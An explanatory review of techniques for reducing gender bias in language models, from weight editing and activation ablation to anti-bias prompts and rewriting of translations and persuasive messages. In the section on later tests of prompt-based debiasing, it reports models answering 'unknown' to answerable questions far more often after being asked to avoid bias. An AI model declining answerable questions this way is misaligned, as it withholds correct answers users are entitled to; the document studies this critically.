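A large language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each word's vector separately. Causal tracing estimates how much each part contributes to a stereotype. Llama 2 7B, for example, continues "The lifeguard laughed because" with "he" 26% of the time and "she" 12%, a gap of 14 points. Tracing that gap takes three runs:

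- a normal run, which records the vectors inside the model
- a run with random noise added to the vector for "lifeguard", which hides the job and shrinks the gap, say to 2 points
- a repeat of the noisy run with one recorded vector put back

If restoring one layer's output brings the gap back to 8 points, this recovers half of what the noise removed. It shows that information about the job passes through that layer, though the information may also reach the model's output by other routes.

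Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LFTF*, used a quicker method. They scored each block by how much it changes the vector passing through it:

score = 1 − cos(vector entering the block, vector leaving the block)

They added up the scores over prompts about professions and treated the highest-scoring block as the one most closely tied to gender bias. But the formula doesn't refer to gender, so a block that greatly changes every text would also score highly. In Qwen2.5 7B, the last of the 28 blocks scored 2,878 and the first scored 2,483, while the second to the 24th all scored below 540. These scores seem to reflect a difference between the ends of the network and its middle more than the location of gender bias.

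In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual weights that store gender bias. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT on stereotypical sentences and another on the same sentences with the gendered words swapped, then compared the most important weights in each. Changing less than 0.5% of the weights was enough to shift the measured bias. However, they had added this bias through fine-tuning, and pretraining may store bias in different weights.

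### Treating a stereotype as a fact

A fact has one right answer, so fact editors make the new answer as probable as possible, which is the wrong goal for correcting a stereotype. Qin and colleagues tried four fact editors on Llama 3.2 3B, including the widely used ROME, MEND and MEMIT. They measured bias as the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The nurse smiled because". Editing raised this score from 0.26 to between 0.90 and 0.98. In their example, the original model gave "she" a probability of 53% and "he" 2%, while the edited model gave "she" 0% and "he" 100%.

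The same thing happened in CodeLlama 7B, a model that writes computer code. After Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited it with ROME in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing*, it gave women a probability of 98.7% in a function for finding better senators.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested seven editing methods on Llama 2 7B. They used pairs of StereoSet sentences in which the model preferred the stereotypical one, and counted an edit as successful if the model then preferred the other. With one edit at a time, ROME succeeded in 96% of cases and left 97% of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged.

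The edits depended heavily on wording. Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to help write three paraphrases of each sentence. After a ROME edit, the edited sentence was more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotype in 95% of cases, but all three of its own paraphrases were more probable than all three of the stereotype's in only 5%. The second test is very strict, since a model that ranked the six paraphrases at random would also pass it 5% of the time. The result therefore shows that the edit raised the probability of one wording far more than that of its equivalents, but it does not prove that the paraphrases stayed biased.

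A useful patch has to cover many stereotypes, but edits interfere with each other as they accumulate. For the methods that change weights, the success rate on sentences already edited fell to about 40% after hundreds of edits. The table shows the effect on other abilities. SERAC stores its edits in a separate memory, and constrained fine-tuning limits how far any weight can move.

| | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | OpenBookQA accuracy | WinoGrande accuracy |
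|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.9 | 31.4% | 69.1% |
| ROME | 47.5 | 14.5% | 50.1% |
| MEMIT | 42.1 | 14.9% | 50.8% |
| SERAC | 54.5 | 17.6% | 38.7% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 64.8 | 31.3% | 68.6% |

WinoGrande questions have two options, so ROME and MEMIT reduced the model to guessing. Guessing would also push its CrowS-Pairs score towards 50. The only method that didn't damage the model barely changed its bias.

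### Projecting the stereotype out of the weights

DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), published in 2024, was designed from the start to reduce bias. It edits feed-forward layers in the middle and upper part of the model, where causal tracing had found the strongest effect. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) describes DAMA and its successor, 2DAMA.

The procedure starts with prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", built from 219 professions and 11 templates. The researchers record what enters each chosen layer and work out which outputs would make "he", "she" or "they" most probable. They then remove the part of the layer's output that correlates with those pronouns. In the newer version, the layer's weights F become

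F′ = (I − W⁺PW) F

W rescales the layer's output so that it varies equally in every direction. P picks out the directions that correlate with the gendered pronouns, W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and subtracting the result from the identity matrix I removes that part of the output. For example, if W changes nothing and only the first coordinate of the output correlates with gender, the formula sets the first row of F to zero. The formula builds LEACE's erasure step into the weights, so the model needs no extra step when it runs.

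Some of the same directions also encode factual gender, which helps the model choose the right pronoun after "The king laughed because". 2DAMA therefore runs the prompts again with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", and keeps directions where the stereotype signal is small compared with the factual one. In one layer of Llama 2 13B, it erased 712 directions and kept 12. This removed 99.6% of the covariance with the stereotype signal, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender.

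Each profession word had two human ratings, one for stereotype and one for factual gender. To test the result, the researchers measured how strongly the gap between "he" and "she" followed each rating. The last column gives the WinoBias gap, measured here in accuracy.

| | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, unedited | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 |
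| DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 26.4 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 |
| DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 20.3 |
| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 |

In these two models, 2DAMA kept more factual gender information than DAMA but more of the stereotype. Both methods narrowed the gap on WinoBias, whose sentences differ from the editing prompts, but at least half of it remained. Accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by about one point in Llama 2 13B and by two to four points in Llama 3.

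Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, which tests more directly whether one patch can work for different tasks. The table gives two WinoMT scores, the stereotype gap and, in brackets, the gap between men and women.

| Prompts used for the edit | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 (3.7) | 26.3 (2.1) | 10.2 (25.7) |
| English only | 28.5 (11.1) | 21.2 (7.9) | 7.0 (31.4) |
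| English, German and Czech | 24.0 (8.1) | 18.7 (23.2) | 1.3 (33.4) |

In all three languages, English prompts reduced the stereotype gap, though only slightly in German, but widened the gap between men and women. Adding translation prompts in German and Czech reduced stereotypes further, but translations into Czech became far less accurate for women than for men.

### Training a network to write the edit

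*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, much smaller network, called the editor, to decide how to change the model's weights. It works on StereoSet sentences, each with a gap that can be filled by a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical or an unrelated word. For a batch of sentences, a program calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each selected weight would affect the bias. The editor takes these gradients as input and produces the changes to add to the weights.

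Two losses train the editor:

L_d = KL(stereotype ‖ anti-stereotype) + KL(anti-stereotype ‖ stereotype)

L_r = KL(unrelated, before the edit ‖ unrelated, after the edit)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first loss, L_d, therefore pushes the model towards similar distributions for the two meaningful sentences. It includes the divergence in both directions so that neither sentence serves as the target, which avoids the overshoot of the fact editors. The second loss, L_r, penalises changes in the model's output for the unrelated sentence. The editor minimises L_d + λL_r.

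| | Gender stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 93.4 → 84.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 94.6 → 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 |

No older method in the comparison came as close to 50 across the four models. The edited Llama 3 preferred the unrelated word in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%, so Xu and colleagues understate the effect on language ability when they describe it as little to none. Without L_r the damage was much worse, with a drop of 52 points in GPT-2. Losses on three question-answering benchmarks were small, except that Llama 3 fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on one.

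The scores in the table are averages over many edited models rather than results for one patched model, because the editor produces a new edit for each batch of test sentences. The edits also seem to have been scored on the same sentences that produced them, in which case the scores don't show how well an edit works on other sentences.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the effect extends to synonyms of the fill-in words. With synonyms, the unedited Llama 3 scored 45.4 on gender instead of 72.3, which left almost no bias to remove and casts doubt on the benchmark too. The edit moved Llama 3 to 49.2 but moved Mistral from 48.2 to 58.2, further from the ideal.

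In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found BiasEdit less reliable when they ran it on three newer models. In Phi-4-mini, the StereoSet gender score rose from 67.5 to 71.2 and accuracy on science questions fell from 61.3% to 37.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.2% to 62.1%.

### Fine-tuning a single block

In LFTF ("Locating First and Then Fine-Tuning"), Qin and colleagues rank the model's blocks and fine-tune only the top one, which is the last block in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The paper gives the loss as P("he") + P("she"). Minimising this sum would make both pronouns less likely, but both ended up near 50%, so the training must have rewarded them.

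The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. The hint score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the model follows a clue such as "his" or "her" in the prompt.

| | Gap between "he" and "she" | Hint score | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.33 | 0.53 | 72.4% | 50.2% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0.01 | 0.01 | 73.0% | – |
| LFTF | 0.10 | 0.67 | 71.4% | 36.9% |
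| DAMA | 0.45 | 0.79 | 71.4% | – |

Fine-tuning every weight gave near-perfect equality by making the model ignore gender even where the prompt stated it. LFTF avoided this in Qwen, but it lowered Llama 3's hint score from 0.53 to 0.39. In mathematics, the model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, which Qin and colleagues call a slight loss. Its scores on code and reading comprehension hardly changed.

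DAMA's poor result is harder to interpret, because the gap depends on the pronouns' total probability as well as how it is split between them. If Llama 2's probabilities for "he" and "she" after "lifeguard" rose from 26% and 12% to 68% and 32%, their ratio would stay about the same but the gap would grow from 0.14 to 0.36. DAMA raised both the gap and the hint score, which would also happen if the edit merely made pronouns more likely.

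The same property hides a side effect of LFTF. For "nurse", Llama 3 originally gave "he" a probability of 4.8% and "she" 50.2%, which left 45% for other words. After LFTF, "he" had 50.1% and "she" had 49.8%, which left about 0.1% for all other words, including "they".

The bias test also closely resembled the training data. Both used the same 262 professions and nine sentence templates, with different combinations in each. An improvement on such a test is weak evidence that bias would also fall in a bedtime story or a CV.

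### Switching off features while the model runs

Researchers can also edit activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes a text, without changing the model's weights. Shan and Mueller (2025) did this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret some of these features. Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution to the activation.

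They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each with a gender, race or level of education. Labelling names tests knowledge that the model should keep, while labelling professions by gender or race reveals stereotypes. They chose features in two ways. One was by their effect on the answer:

effect = log P(answer with the feature) − log P(answer with the feature set to zero)

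The other method used how closely a feature's activity correlated with a group. They then removed up to 100 features per layer and measured how far the model's labels were from an even split or, for education, from US labour statistics.

Removing the features with the largest effect on gender labels for names cut gender bias in professions by 6.1% and slightly improved the labelling of names. This supports the idea that a model can lose some stereotypes and still recognise gender. But the reduction was small, and most professions showed no change. For race, the same approach cut bias by 34.2%, but removing only the features that both methods had selected could raise it by more than 95%.

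The education task provides the clearest evidence against a universal set of features. The table shows how removing features found with that task affected all three biases.

| Features chosen by | Education bias | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | +75.5% | −9.7% | −9.4% |
| Correlation with a group | −30.7% | −4% | +3% |

Removing the first set of features made the model default to "Bachelor's degree" for jobs that need different qualifications, apparently because those features had helped it tell the jobs apart. A developer who measured only gender and race would have missed this problem and judged the edit a success.

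Activation edits have done better in one realistic application. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on hiring decisions, with details such as company descriptions and selective hiring criteria included. Anti-bias prompts that had worked in simple tests failed when these details were added, but removing race and gender directions from the activations still kept the gaps between groups small. This is good evidence for editing activations in hiring, where a decision rarely requires knowing a candidate's race or gender, but the same edit could do harm in translation, where the correct wording often depends on gender.

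### Using the patch only when it seems relevant

Acmite, published in October 2026, tries to limit side effects by leaving the patch off most of the time. Lan and colleagues collected 3,953 stereotypes, such as the idea that women lack technical competence, and paired each with a fair statement about individual skill. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small removable addition to the weights, with three aims:

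- to keep the model's answers to neutral prompts
- to make the answer the same whether or not the prompt includes a stereotype
- to make the answer with a stereotype match the answer with the fair statement

A separate program compares each user prompt with the stored stereotypes and switches the adapter on only if the similarity is at least 0.60.

| | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | Average on three general tests |
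|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1 → 55.6 | 67.5 → 64.4 | 73.1% → 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.5 → 56.3 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 68.2% → 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 59.4 | 70.7 → 68.1 | 75.5% → 74.3% |

The changes are all improvements, but they are small, and those for Qwen3 amount to a few sentences. On BBQ, the bias score moved closer to zero in all three models, although Qwen3 had almost no bias on ambiguous questions to begin with.

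The switch preserves much of the model's ability by limiting when the adapter is active. In Phi-4-mini, the adapter was active for under 1% of the science and mathematics questions. With the adapter always on, accuracy fell by about 4 points on science, 3.5 on mathematics and 8 on everyday physical reasoning.

The switch could also miss bias, because it checks whether a prompt resembles a known stereotype, and a CV with a woman's name or a request for a story about a bear may not. Lan and colleagues include a few free-text examples, including one about tied job candidates, in which the adapter avoided inventing differences between people. They selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

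### Effects on other biases

An edit that reduces gender bias may also change how a model treats race or religion. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested this on ten models with four techniques: BiasEdit, an anti-bias prompt, projecting a bias direction out of one layer, and projecting it out of the last five layers. Each technique targeted gender, race, religion and profession in turn, for 160 interventions in total. The paper then measured all four biases with StereoSet.

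StereoSet's combined score for bias and fluency was the measure of overall quality. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of interventions. Scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. For instance, targeting race lowered the score for profession by 3.2 points on average.

BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, but its results varied more than any other technique's. The prompt reduced the score in 45% of runs, projection from five layers in 42.5%, and projection from one layer in 35%. A technique with no real effect would reduce the score in about half of its runs by chance.

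Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap in how models store concepts such as gender and religion. That is plausible, but general damage to the model could produce some of the same results, because the combined score also falls when a model gets worse at language, and language modelling declined on average in seven of the ten models. The religion results are also noisy because they rest on only 78 examples.

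Yan and colleagues had reported the opposite kind of spillover. When they used ROME to edit a model on sentences about race, its preference also reversed in 34% of gender pairs, which they took as evidence that debiasing generalises. But they included only pairs where the model was already biased, so any reversal counted as an improvement. Even a model reduced to guessing would have reversed about half of them. Chand and colleagues did not select sentences this way, so their less encouraging result is more trustworthy.

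### What a patch for all tasks would have to show

Showing that an edit reduces bias for all tasks would require testing one fixed version of the edited model. That version should be less biased in several unrelated applications, including free writing, with prompts unlike those used to make the edit. It should also keep its general abilities and its knowledge of factual gender, and show no increase in other biases. The improvement should last when another developer fine-tunes the model.

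| | Bias tests | Language and general ability | Applications | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA and 2DAMA | Pronouns after professions, WinoBias | Text prediction, science and knowledge questions | Translation into three languages | – |
| BiasEdit | StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet language score, three question sets | – | – |
| LFTF | Pronouns after professions, with and without hints | Ten benchmarks, including mathematics and code | – | – |
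| Feature removal in Gemma 2 | Labels for professions, Winogender | Recognising names | – | – |
| Acmite | BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs | Science, mathematics, physical reasoning | – | A few selected examples |

2DAMA has the broadest evidence, covering coreference and translation as well as sentences like those used for the edit. Its translation results show why broad testing matters, since the stereotype gap shrank but translations about women became less accurate relative to those about men. Acmite has the best evidence of preserving general abilities, but it does so mainly by staying inactive, and it reduces bias only modestly. BiasEdit's large improvements depend on a new edit for each batch and did not hold up well in other researchers' tests. LFTF's bias results come almost entirely from variations on its training prompts.

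None of these experiments fine-tuned an edited model for a new task and measured its bias again. The translation experiment edited a model that was already fine-tuned. Earlier studies of BERT and RoBERTa found that fine-tuning can restore associations that debiasing had weakened. When an edit changes only one block or a few layers, later training can rebuild those associations using the many other weights.

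## Patching from outside the model with instructions and rewriting

Most people who use a commercial model can't edit its weights. They can still change the instructions it receives or the text it produces, and some services let them adjust how it selects words. These fixes are meant to keep bias out of what users see, but they leave the model as biased as before.

### Lowering the probability of biased words

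In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) first checked whether models can recognise undesirable text. They gave a model a text, asked whether it contained a particular kind of undesirable content, such as "a threat", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The largest model, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, agreed with an automatic toxicity rater 87.3% of the time. The smallest, a version of GPT-2, did no better than chance.

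Their repair, Self-Debias, calculates the probabilities of the next word twice. The first calculation uses the user's text, x. The second puts a sentence in front of it, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". Words that become more probable after this sentence are the ones the method treats as biased:

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x with the added sentence)

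new p(w) ∝ α(w) · p(w | x), where α(w) = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ(w)) otherwise

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 20% after "The nurse said that", and the added sentence changes these to 90% and 10%. Δ for "she" is −0.10. With λ = 10, α is 0.37, and "she" falls to 60%. With λ = 50, α reaches the minimum of 0.01 that Schick and colleagues set, and "she" falls to 4%. A high λ can reverse a bias because the formula lowers the probabilities of suspect words but has no target balance.

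Schick and colleagues avoided asking for text that is "not sexist" because models of the time handled negation badly, and because a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism.

The ideal CrowS-Pairs gender score is 50. With λ = 50, the score fell from 58.0 to 51.9 in BERT-base, from 55.3 to 54.2 in BERT-large and from 58.4 to 54.2 in RoBERTa. These drops equal 16, 3 and 11 of the test's 262 gender pairs. The evidence on toxicity is stronger. Human raters found undesirable content, such as insults or threats, about half as often in GPT-2's text after the repair, and rated the text as slightly more fluent.

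Meade and colleagues found that Self-Debias reduced GPT-2's fluency only slightly, raising perplexity from 30.2 to 31.9. But it works only during text generation, so it can't reduce bias in a biography classifier that uses the model's vectors as input. It also requires the model's probabilities for every possible next word, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Asking the model to avoid bias

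Two years later, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested a repair that anyone can use. They added a request to each question: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A third condition also had the model write out how it might avoid bias before answering. The models were Anthropic chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

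On BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer, the request reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and the request plus reasoning reduced it by about 84%. These figures average nine kinds of bias. Gender bias was low before the request, so there was less of it to remove.

The gender results come mainly from Winogender. Without a request, the probability of a female pronoun correlated at about 0.6 with women's share of each occupation. With the request and reasoning, the correlation in the largest model fell to nearly 0, mostly because the model switched to "their". When the researchers instead told it to match its pronouns to women's share of each occupation, using female pronouns 90% of the time for an occupation that is 90% female, the correlation was close to 1. An instruction can therefore move a model towards either standard of fairness, but somebody has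 to choose the standard.

Asking a model to avoid bias can also make it overcorrect. In a test on race, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a class. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to say yes for Black students than for otherwise identical white students. When it was asked to avoid bias and reasoned before answering, it was 7 points more likely to say yes for Black students.

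Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to morally self-correct appears at about 22 billion parameters, but acknowledged that they had not checked whether small changes in wording would alter the results. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold.

### What later tests found

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested both ideas on other models. When they asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whether answers were biased, it flagged over 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. A model that flags almost everything will also catch nearly all the biased answers, so a high detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is reported too.

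They then used Ganguli and colleagues' request with reasoning on BBQ. Half of BBQ's questions include enough information to answer them, so "unknown" is the wrong answer to those questions.

| | Correct, information missing | Correct, information given | Answered "unknown", information given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% → 62.0% | 44.0% → 32.7% | 31.2% → 43.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.9% → 85.3% | 77.3% → 37.1% | 13.4% → 54.3% |
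| GPT-3.5 | 78.6% → 98.0% | 89.1% → 71.5% | 7.1% → 26.8% |

The request made the models decline to answer more often, whether or not declining was right. BBQ's bias score doesn't reflect this because it excludes "unknown" answers on questions that give enough information to answer. On those questions, another prompt improved Mistral's bias score from 4.7% to 3.1%, but its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 17.1%.

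Yang and colleagues also removed the "unknown" option. On the questions without enough information, Mistral chose the stereotyped answer 57.3% of the time and the opposite one 41.6% without the request, compared with 49.1% and 47.6% with it. But the request also raised Mistral's wrong answers to the answerable questions from 12.0% to 32.7%, so the more even split may reflect more random answering rather than less bias.

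The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Ganguli and colleagues found consistently high accuracy on answerable questions in all three conditions, and the models in Yang and colleagues' table are old. But the newer models Yang and colleagues tried on CrowS-Pairs, up to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral, also tended to evade the question.

Other researchers looked at whether models understand what they are correcting. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models made poor use of outside feedback on their answers. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) cites evidence that models can't identify which group a stereotype concerns while correcting it. According to *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), self-correction improves a model's output but barely changes the signs of immoral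 content in its internal vectors.

Someone who only uses a model's output may not care what its vectors contain, but they may worry that an anti-bias prompt will stop working when the task changes. There is good evidence for that. *Bias after Prompting* found no prompt that consistently broke the link between a model's original bias and its bias in the task. Anti-bias prompts also failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring test, and a sentence about diversity seems to have backfired in Gerszberg and colleagues' study.

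### Showing both translations

A different approach is to repair the finished text. The best-documented example in a product is Google Translate. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", and the program used to translate *o bir doktor* as "he is a doctor" but *o bir hemşire* as "she is a nurse".

In December 2018 Google began showing a feminine and a masculine translation together. It did so for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for Turkish phrases and sentences translated into English. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, described three steps for the Turkish sentences:

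- A classifier, trained on thousands of examples rated by people, decides whether the sentence leaves gender open. About 10% of Turkish queries do.
- The translation model produces a feminine, a masculine and a default version, using a tag that states the gender.
- A check confirms that the first two have the right gender and are otherwise identical. If one says "really" and the other "actually", the user sees only the default.

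The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but the system showed both versions for only about 60% of eligible queries. This first system also required retraining the translation model, so the fix was only partly outside the model.

Google extended the method to English-to-Spanish translation, but the two translations often differed in more than gender, and every new source language needed its own classifier. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes a replacement that rewrites the finished translation. The system translates once and checks whether a gender-neutral source has produced a gendered result. If so, a separate model rewrites the translation with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else changed.

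To train the rewriter, Google swapped the pronouns in a large collection of English text. Where a pronoun had two possible counterparts, a language model picked the more natural one. The rewriter doesn't need examples from the source language, which made it easier to add translation into English from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. The rewriter also replaced the older Turkish system.

The rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time, and when the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. Google measured bias as how often a translation specified a gender when the source did not. The new system reduced this by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. For Turkish, the reduction was 95%, compared with 60% for the old method.

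Google reported these figures itself, but they measure the translations users receive, and few debiasing methods from that period were tested on what users receive. Showing users both options also means Google doesn't have to decide how many doctors should be women.

According to Google's current help page, the feature works for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, and it doesn't work with every Translate option. The page lists only feminine and masculine versions, although Google said in 2018 that it planned to address non-binary gender. Two versions are also too few for a sentence about two people of unknown gender, which has four possible combinations of feminine and masculine.

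### Rewriting a message to match its twin

Pronouns are easy to find and swap, but tone is harder. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested whether rewriting can even out the style of messages written for women and for men. The study used 660 pairs of short persuasive messages about climate and energy, written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large. Each pair shared the same topic, position, region and age group, and differed only in the intended reader's gender.

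Qwen2.5 7B rewrote messages to bring each closer to its twin. A rewrite could replace the original only if it kept most of the wording and DeepSeek V3.1 rated the pair as more alike than before. Gemma 4 31B then rated the final pairs without being told who the messages were for or which had changed. It scored the differences in assertiveness, certainty, pressure to act and warmth, each from 0 (none) to 3 (strong), and gave a separate overall rating.

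Islam compared several rules for choosing which message to edit. Some use the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), a score that a program calculates from words expressing agency, certainty and commands. The table gives the change in Gemma's ratings, with 95% confidence intervals. The averages include pairs that were left unchanged because they had no acceptable rewrite.

| Message edited | Average of the four ratings | Overall rating |
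|---|---|---|
| The one with the lower PBI | −0.009 (−0.018 to 0.000) | −0.017 (−0.029 to −0.006) |
| The one with the higher PBI | −0.010 (−0.019 to 0.000) | −0.021 (−0.035 to −0.008) |
| One chosen at random | −0.004 (−0.011 to 0.003) | −0.015 (−0.027 to −0.003) |
| Whichever rewrite DeepSeek scored better | −0.022 (−0.033 to −0.010) | −0.032 (−0.049 to −0.017) |
| Both | −0.027 (−0.038 to −0.018) | −0.035 (−0.050 to −0.021) |

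In the unedited pairs, the difference averaged about 0.71 on the four ratings and 1.25 on the overall rating, so even the best rule removed only 3% to 4% of it. Editing both messages improved the overall rating of 23 pairs, worsened none and left 637 unchanged, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice the change.

The fourth rule beat the first mainly because it edited more pairs (36.7% against 20.9%). Most of the advantage remained in a comparison that edited the same pairs without using DeepSeek's choice between the two messages.

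### When the target improves and the result gets worse

Islam also tried three methods aimed only at narrowing the PBI gap between the two messages, which initially averaged 0.73. Olmo 3.1 32B served as a second independent evaluator.

| Method | PBI gap afterwards | Change in Gemma's average rating | Change in Olmo's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing individual words by rule | 0.31 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
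| Accepting every rewrite by Qwen | 0.57 | +0.090 | +0.103 |
| Accepting only rewrites that passed the PBI and wording checks | 0.50 | +0.033 | +0.046 |

All three methods narrowed the gap they targeted, but they also made the messages less alike according to both evaluators. Each method raised Gemma's average rating by more than 0.027, the most that the editing rules lowered it.

One possible reason is that the PBI adds its parts together. Suppose one message scores 1 for agency and 2 for certainty, and its twin scores 1 and 0. Raising the twin's agency to 3 makes both totals 3, but the messages still differ by 2 in certainty and now also by 2 in agency. The index also leaves out warmth, which was higher in the messages for women. Islam did not test which of these explains the result.

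### Why the selecting judge can't grade the result

The procedure replaces an original only when DeepSeek gives the rewrite a lower score, so accepting even one rewrite lowers DeepSeek's average score. If DeepSeek had also provided the final ratings, rewriting would therefore have appeared to work however bad the rewrites were.

If 100 rewrites make no real difference, random error could still lead the judge to rate 50 pairs as 0.25 points more alike and 50 as 0.25 points less alike. The procedure would keep the first 50 rewrites and discard the rest, for an average "improvement" of 0.125 points across all 100 pairs. A second judge with unrelated errors would find an average change of about zero.

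Islam's first experiment illustrates the difference. It always edited the message with the lower PBI, using a separate set of rewrites. DeepSeek's score for the four styles improved by construction, but Gemma's changed by −0.010 (confidence interval −0.021 to 0.0004), so the true change could be zero. Olmo's score fell more clearly, by 0.028.

A separate judge removes the circularity but may still be wrong. Olmo's certainty ratings were on average 0.78 points higher than Gemma's for the same pairs, a far larger difference than any effect of editing. Comparing edited and unedited pairs with the same judge cancels out a constant difference like this, but doesn't show which judge is closer to what readers perceive. The only human check used one person, whose ratings of 160 pairs correlated weakly with the models' (0.21 to 0.35).

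### What can be repaired from outside

The main advantage of an outside repair is that it works on models whose internals only the company can access, and developers can test it on the text users will read rather than rely on a better score on internal vectors to carry over. If the company replaces the model, developers can still use the same rewriter and test, although the results may change.

The two rewriting systems differ most in how easily a program can check them. A correct rewrite in Google Translate changes only the gender, so software can reject rewrites that do anything else. Changing a message's tone requires altering other words, which also carry meaning. Automatic checks flagged possible changes of meaning in about two-thirds of Islam's edited gender messages. These flags are unreliable, but some rewrites did change the meaning. In one pair from the study's age comparisons,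 a rewrite turned "young women" into "senior women" and removed practical advice on saving energy. In another pair, the messages became more alike because the rewriting made them more forceful.

Stricter checks prevent some of this damage but reduce coverage. Google's first system left out about 40% of eligible queries, partly because it rejected any pair with a difference unrelated to gender. In Islam's study, editing both messages risked changing the meaning of fewer pairs than letting DeepSeek choose (15.5% against 24.1%), but it changed half as many pairs.

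Rewriting also can't fix a biased decision. Making a rejection letter more polite doesn't change the outcome, and a "yes" or "no" to an interview has no tone to adjust. Even for text, Islam's method needs both versions of a message. A chatbot that answers a woman has no matching answer to a man, so the developer would have to generate one for every reply to find out whether there was a difference to correct.
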